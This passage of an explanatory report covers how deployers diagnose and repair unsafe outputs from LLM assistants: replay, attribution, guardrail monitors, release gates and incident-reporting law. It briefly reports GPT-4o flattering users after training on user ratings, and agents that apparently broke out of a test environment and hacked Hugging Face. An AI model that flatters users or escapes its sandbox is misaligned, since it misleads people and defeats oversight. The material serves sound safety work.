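If engineers add each change separately to the old system, the measured effects sum to 2 + 1 = 3 points, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. If they instead remove each change separately from the new system, the effects sum to 14 + 13 = 27 points, more than the whole rise.

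Shah divides the credit with *Shapley values*, which average each change's contribution over all possible orders. Here the documents get (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 points and the model gets (1 + 13) / 2 = 7, which add up to 15. Each additional suspected change doubles the number of combinations, so ten changes would have 1,024 combinations. Shah therefore samples some of the orders at random. In a synthetic test where two steps caused a failure only when combined, this method gave them almost equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45.

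The averages are a fair way to share credit, but they don't predict the effect of a repair. The engineer can read that effect from the table of rates. Removing the archive would lower the rate to 6%, and going back to the old model would lower it to 7%.

Interactions also occur in real experiments. To find out why the later Opus version was harsher, Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had each version assign new scores from both sets, with the paper at hand. The later version's critiques lowered the share of accepted papers by 50 percentage points when the earlier version did the scoring, but by 23 when the later version did. Tests of one change at a time would miss a fault that arises only when changes are combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that such a combination may have caused the GPT-4o update to flatter users, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

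### What blocks replay

If the application never saved the content of a request, the engineer can only test similar requests. Saved content can also be incomplete. For example, the deployer may have deleted an old file because the law required it, and the engineer can't recover the text from the hash in the trace.

Tools with side effects also make replay difficult, because twenty replays of the request about the locked account could open twenty real tickets. The engineer can supply stored results instead of calling the tools, but no stored results exist for calls that only the new model makes. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and do not cover real ones with side effects.

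If the provider retires the old model, the engineer loses a row of the table. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, by Guo's count. Even using a dated model name may not bring back the old behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June under the model name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The effect under study was strong in May and absent in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, though this is only one case. When a provider announces a retirement, the deployer should run the regression set on the old model one last time with the current documents, because nobody can collect those answers later.

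A replay can also differ from the original because of something that nobody recorded. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed agent runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the record. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the 29 original mismatches were harmless. In 24 of them, the printed text about login tokens differed, but the run ended with the same stored data and test result. In four others, the stored data differed, but the test result didn't.

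Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that replays can match one another and still differ from the original run. They saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies from each point always matched, but they differed from the live run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. An engineer should therefore compare a replay with the original trace before trusting it.

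### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse that August and September.

| Fault | Models | Effect | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | From August 5; fix deployed from September 4 |
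| Wrong server setting | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | From late August; rolled back between September 4 and 12 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16%. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff didn't connect them with such an ordinary change. This was an interaction like the one in the table of rates, since the routine change would presumably have done no harm without the routing error. The compiler bug also surfaced after another change. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally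 hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

Because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints looked like random, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users reported, and the company says this was because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests must also have made detection harder. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a test of 1,000 would include only about eight of them. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

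Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The compiler bug was hard to reproduce anyway, because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

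A company using Sonnet 4 would have found no new model version in its traces, but it might have been able to identify the affected requests. Misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so a company that used the model both there and elsewhere could have compared the results. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bad answers were concentrated in particular conversations.

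All three faults lowered the quality of answers. The postmortem doesn't show that they caused unsafe outputs.

### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model endpoint was unaffected this time, and the causes were three changes in the application:

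- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began to clear old reasoning from the context when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the application then cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The repair came on April 10.
- On April 16, it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt. It removed them on April 20.

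Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the context bug from Anthropic's staff, who took over a week to find and confirm its cause. A deployer with full traces could have looked for a sudden fall in input tokens after a long pause.

The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found their effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It says the limits caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes. These faults, too, affected quality rather than safety.

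Some investigations don't find a main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent. The team found several small faults rather than one large one, along with gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

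## How findings change the controls

If an engineer traces the unsafe alarm answers to the archive of security audits, the deployer can stop most of them within minutes by removing the archive from the search. Retraining a guardrail to recognise such answers could take weeks. Deployers often need a fast control to limit the harm and a slower one to remove the cause, and either can create new problems.

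### Matching the control to the cause

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a system like the company assistant.

| Control | Speed | Side effects | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a document | Minutes | Employees lose its harmless content, and other passages move up in the search | Harmful test questions no longer retrieve the answer |
| Pin or disable a tool | Minutes | A pinned tool misses security fixes, and without the tool the model may guess | Probes match the baseline, or traces show no more calls |
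| Roll back a system prompt | Minutes | Faults that the newer prompt had fixed return | The text hash matches the old version, and the regression set returns to its old rate |
| Roll back a model | Minutes to a day, if the provider still offers it | Every answer changes, not only the unsafe ones | The endpoint detector and the regression set both match the baseline |
| Recalibrate or retrain a guardrail | Days to weeks, mostly for labelling | It may block more harmless answers | Fresh labels show fewer misses without many more false blocks |
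| Restrict a feature | Minutes | Everyone loses the feature | Traces show no more use, and the unsafe-output rate falls |
| Send cases to a person | Hours to set up, then a delay for each case | Staff time, private text seen by more people | A second reviewer agrees with a random sample of decisions |

More than one control may reduce the unsafe-output rate. In the replay where new documents and a new model together raised the rate to 20%, removing the archive would lower it to 6% and going back to the old model would lower it to 7%. Removing the archive is the better choice because few employees need old audits, and the provider will eventually retire the old model. But the new model would still summarise the next harmful document that someone uploads, so the deployer should also adjust the output guardrail.

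A quarantine has to cover the search index, any copies of the file and any notes about it in the assistant's memory. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that an operator can correct or delete a memory entry without retraining the model. Engineers should rerun the nightly search test immediately after the removal, because a passage that ranked just below the cutoff may now enter the context.

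Rollbacks also need care. Suppose version 14 of the system prompt fixed a leak of personnel data and version 15 caused the new problem. An engineer who goes back to version 13 to be safe would bring back the leak. An old prompt may also be untested with a new model. Pinning the version of a remote tool has no effect on the vendor's server, so the only fast option may be to disable the tool and instruct the model to tell users that it can't access any tickets.

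Human review is expensive, and Abbas and colleagues give a formula for deciding when it pays. The expected cost of a request is

cᵢ + qᵣ · cᵣ + qₕ · cₕ + Σ pₖ · Lₖ

where cᵢ is the cost of the first answer, qᵣ and qₕ are the probabilities of a retry and of human review, cᵣ and cₕ are their costs, and pₖ is the probability of a failure that does damage Lₖ. Suppose one in 1,000 requests leads the assistant to open a wrong ticket, which wastes $50 of staff time. If a person reviews 2% of requests at $4 each, and this cuts the errors to one in 5,000, the review costs 8 cents per request and saves 4. If the deployer could get the same benefit by reviewing only the riskiest 0.5%, the cost would be 2 cents and the review would pay for itself.

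Abbas and colleagues exclude severe harms, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, from this sum. Instead, they cap the probability of each, so that a deployer can't offset a leak against savings elsewhere. They also warn that reviewers, including experts, tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. A reviewer who sees the guardrail's verdict first may simply confirm it.

### Checking that the rate really fell

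Unsafe outputs often become rarer after an alarm even if nobody does anything, because a more ordinary day usually follows an unusually bad one. Replaying the same requests with and without the control keeps the deployer from mistaking such a fall for an effect of the control. The deployer should then confirm the result by labeling live outputs, and detecting a fall takes as many labels as detecting the rise did.

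The deployer should check the side effects in the same test. A guardrail that blocks every answer about alarms would bring the rate for those requests to zero, but employees could no longer find out whom to call when an alarm goes off.

### A complete repair loop for a guardrail

In August 2026, Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, described a loop that covers detection, repair and testing. It addresses a guardrail whose verdicts no longer match the deployer's policy. The guardrail reads each request together with the model's answer, and the loop has five steps:

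1. **Estimate errors.** A *probe*, here a small statistical model rather than a test input, reads the guardrail's internal activations and estimates the probability that its verdict is wrong. If the verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.
2. **Raise an alarm.** A cumulative-sum test counts how often the probes have doubts about a verdict. It raises an alarm if this happens much more often than in normal traffic, and it needs no labels to do so.
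3. **Label fresh cases.** After an alarm, the deployer labels 300 recent exchanges and refits the probes.
4. **Test the repair.** A gate checks the new probes on another 300 labelled exchanges. It accepts them if sensitivity is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and the share of harmless exchanges blocked is at most 5 points above.
5. **Try again or escalate.** If the gate rejects the repair, the deployer adds another 300 labels, up to 1,200 in total. If that also fails, it fine-tunes the guardrail itself.

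"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict lets a violation through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes gave better agreement with the policy than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

Reversing doubtful verdicts helped even before any drift. Across three guardrails and two datasets, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the guardrails had missed, but in one case the share of harmless exchanges blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the reference labels by applying a written policy. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels, agreement rose in four of the six combinations of guardrail and dataset and fell in two, so part of the gain came from matching GPT-5-Nano's labels.

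The drift simulation mixed a category of harm that the probes had never seen, such as fraud, into recorded traffic. The category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By that point, roughly 420 exchanges from the new category had passed through the system. On unchanged traffic, the monitor gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs. A simpler test of the guardrail's score distribution also detected the drift in all 100 runs, at a median share of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms. The main advantage of the probes is therefore that a deployer can refit them with few resources, rather than better drift detection.

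### What the 79 repairs mean

In 100 simulated episodes, the loop held the earlier standard in 79, and 64 of these needed only one round of labelling. The loop used a median of 600 labels, including those for the gate, and a maximum of 1,500. When Sandoval and Topcu let the labelling continue until the data ran out, the loop held the standard in 87 episodes.

Sensitivity rose in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. In the episodes that passed, median sensitivity was already 79% before repair. The required minimum was 76% in the one episode for which Sandoval and Topcu give the full standard. Many episodes probably passed because the drift had done little damage.

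The gate is also imprecise. In that episode, 47 of its 300 exchanges were unsafe, and the probes had to catch at least 36 of them to pass. Probes with a true sensitivity of 81%, the level before the drift, would still fail about one time in six, and probes whose sensitivity had dropped to 70% would pass about one time in five. When violations are rare, a deployer should label more unsafe cases for the gate rather than more cases overall.

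Sandoval and Topcu ran fine-tuning, the last resort, only once. It raised the guardrail's own sensitivity by 6.3 points, but in four of five training runs the guardrail then blocked too many harmless exchanges. With refitted probes, all five fine-tuned versions met the standard on a larger test set. The original guardrail with refitted probes did too, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

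Repeated repairs can also erode sensitivity, because the sensitivity after each accepted repair becomes the standard for the next. With a tolerance of 5 points, sensitivity could fall from 81% to 61% over four repairs, all of them accepted under the rule. A deployer can prevent this by also testing every repair against the original acceptance standard.

The method requires the deployer to read the guardrail's internal state, which is possible with an open model on its own servers but usually not with a rented one. Probes that used only the output score caught far fewer of the violations the guardrail missed, 10% instead of 35% for Llama Guard 3 on one dataset. The labels must also reflect the deployer's policy, and the fresh cases must resemble the traffic that caused the alarm. Sandoval and Topcu tested the full loop on one guardrail with short English exchanges and artificial drift, so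 its performance on long sessions or retrieved documents is unknown.

### Gates for updates

A gate can also stop a harmful change before it reaches users. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li proposed one for deployers who rent their models in *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026). The deployer writes a *production contract*, a list of measurable requirements, and sorts its test requests into categories of risk. An update must meet the threshold in every category, and any failure triggers a review.

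Separate categories matter because an average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the company assistant's regression set gives these results:

| Category | Tests | Unsafe with the old model | Unsafe with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Personnel data | 100 | 6 | 3 |
| Harassment | 150 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 23 (7.7%) | 20 (6.7%) |

The new model looks safer overall, but it gives four times as many unsafe answers about physical security.

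Chishti and colleagues tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed when the model changed. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change by the provider, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain the failure. If a request passes five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

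They chose their thresholds by intuition and say that calibrating them is an open problem. With a threshold of zero violations, an update with a true violation rate of 0.1% would fail a test of 1,000 answers 63% of the time. For most rules, the deployer should instead set a maximum violation rate and test enough answers to measure the actual rate.

A gate works only if the deployer controls when the update takes effect. If the provider has already replaced the model behind a fixed name, the gate can at best detect the change and switch the assistant to a fallback model, which the deployer has to test in advance.

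### Counting changed outcomes

The regression set can also show how many requests the assistant now treats differently. Abbas and colleagues propose the statistic

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t of the system gives to request x, such as answering, refusing or sending the case to a person. D is the share of requests for which the type changes. For 1,000 test requests, the results of an update might be:

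| Old version | New version answers | New version refuses | New version sends to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 820 | 30 | 10 |
| Refused | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Sent to a person | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The assistant refuses 120 requests in both versions, so a dashboard of refusal rates would show no change. But 75 requests changed type, which gives D = 7.5%. The 30 requests that the assistant used to refuse and now answers are the ones to read first.

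Since answers vary between runs, D will be above zero even without an update. The deployer should run the old version twice and calculate D between those runs. If that gives 5%, much of the 7.5% may be noise.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D can't detect a change in an answer's content. If the assistant used to answer the alarm question with a phone number and now answers with steps for disabling the alarm, both responses have the type "answer". The deployer therefore needs safety labels as well. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and does not test the statistic.

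### Old incidents and fresh cases

Every confirmed incident should go into the regression set, because faults recur. Grok gave antisemitic replies after instructions that xAI had retired came back into use, and Anthropic's compiler bug surfaced when engineers removed a workaround that had hidden it. The stored test must include the documents, tool results and earlier turns that the model read, since the question alone may not reproduce the failure. It should also include reworded versions of the request, or an engineer could pass the test by adding a prompt instruction that forbids only the original wording.

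A test set built only from past incidents is a poor guide to how the system will handle new departments, documents and tools, and engineers gradually adapt the system to it. In OpenAI's comparison, replays of recent conversations predicted changes in real use far better than prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one.

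The deployer should report results on old incidents separately from results on a random sample of recent requests. Even one failure on an old incident means that a known fault has returned. The failure rate on the recent sample estimates how often the updated assistant would violate the policy in current use. A combined failure rate would have no clear meaning, because it would depend on how many old incidents the deployer happened to record.

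### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had most of these checks in place in April 2025, when it released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users. It had offline tests, a trial with a small share of users and hands-on testing by experts. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it. It had researched related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for flattery.

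The trial was less independent than it looked, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also used those ratings to compare models. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in a trial that uses the same ratings. OpenAI admitted in its first account of the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

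OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. It was sensible to apply the fast, partial control before the slower, full one. Neither account gives the rate of flattering answers before or after either step, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt change helped.

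The company then changed its release rules:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality can now block a release, as other safety problems already could.
- Indirect measurements or expert judgement can be enough to block it, even when user trials look good.
- Tests for flattery become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
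- OpenAI announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

Giving weight to expert doubts is reasonable, but this case alone can't show how much weight they deserve. Testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. A deployer can measure this by having testers record their doubts before each release and later comparing them with the measured results.

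### How controls change the data

Every control affects the evidence the deployer collects afterwards. If the output guardrail blocks an unsafe draft, no employee sees or reports it, and it won't appear in a sample of delivered answers. A tighter guardrail can therefore make the assistant look safer even if the model drafts as many unsafe answers as before.

To measure both, the deployer has to label some of the blocked drafts. Suppose the guardrail blocks 1,000 of 100,000 drafts, and reviewers label random samples from each group:

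| | Total | Labelled | Unsafe in the sample | Estimated unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 150 |
| Delivered | 99,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 59 |

The unsafe rate is about 0.06% when measured on delivered answers alone, but 0.21% of the model's drafts are unsafe. The guardrail stops about 150 of 209 unsafe drafts, or 72%, and about 850 of its 1,000 blocks are false alarms. These estimates are rough because the delivered sample contains only three unsafe answers. The true share of unsafe drafts the guardrail stops could be anywhere from about 46% to 92%.

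The same gap can spoil retraining. If only delivered answers are labelled, the new training data will contain the violations that the guardrail missed but none that it caught. The retrained guardrail may then stop recognising the kinds of violation it used to catch.

The traffic a guardrail lets through needs auditing because, as Sandoval and Topcu note, the harmful exchanges it misses don't change its block count. Their own monitor had a related problem when they introduced several new categories of harm in succession. After each accepted repair, the monitor treated the latest category as normal, and in the longest series more than half of the "normal" traffic came from such categories. In two of the five series, the monitor then failed to react to the next category. New labels were collected only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether the missed traffic was harmless. A small random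 audit every week, whether or not an alarm has gone off, would supply those labels.

Quarantines and restrictions also hide evidence. Once the archive is out of the index, live traffic can't show whether it would still cause unsafe answers, for example after a guardrail update. The deployer can test this in *shadow mode*, by restoring the archive to a copy of the assistant whose answers no employee sees. The copy must use simulated tools so that it doesn't open real tickets. Employees who are refused an answer may reword the question or stop asking, so a fall in harmful requests after a new restriction doesn't prove that fewer people want the forbidden information.

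### Duties to monitor and report

Most of the new legal duties apply to companies that develop models or sell high-risk systems, not to a firm that runs an assistant for its own staff.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | At most 15 days, less for the gravest cases | With the high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
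| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. In practice, this reporting should begin at the same time as the other high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus postponed. The Act also requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. Deployers must monitor how the systems perform and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template.

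The definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have criticised several of the definition's terms as vague. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A company that only rents such a model doesn't have to file this report.

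California's law sets a much higher bar. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *critical safety incident* has to involve one of the following:

- access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
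- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A chatbot answer that led to one person's death would normally fall outside this list, but could be a serious incident under the EU definition if the system were high-risk.

Even a serious security breach may not meet California's threshold for reporting AI incidents. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information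 on serious incidents.

New York defines an incident as California does but sets a shorter reporting deadline. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the reporting duty applies regardless of the developer's revenue, but only to models developed, deployed or operated in New York. Academic institutions are exempt. In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must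 also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents.

None of these laws would require the company to report the alarm answer. If the assistant sent an employee's health data to the help-desk vendor, data protection law might require a report even if the AI laws don't. Both states also accept incident reports from members of the public, so an employee or deployer who learns of a critical incident involving a rented model can report it without relying on the developer.
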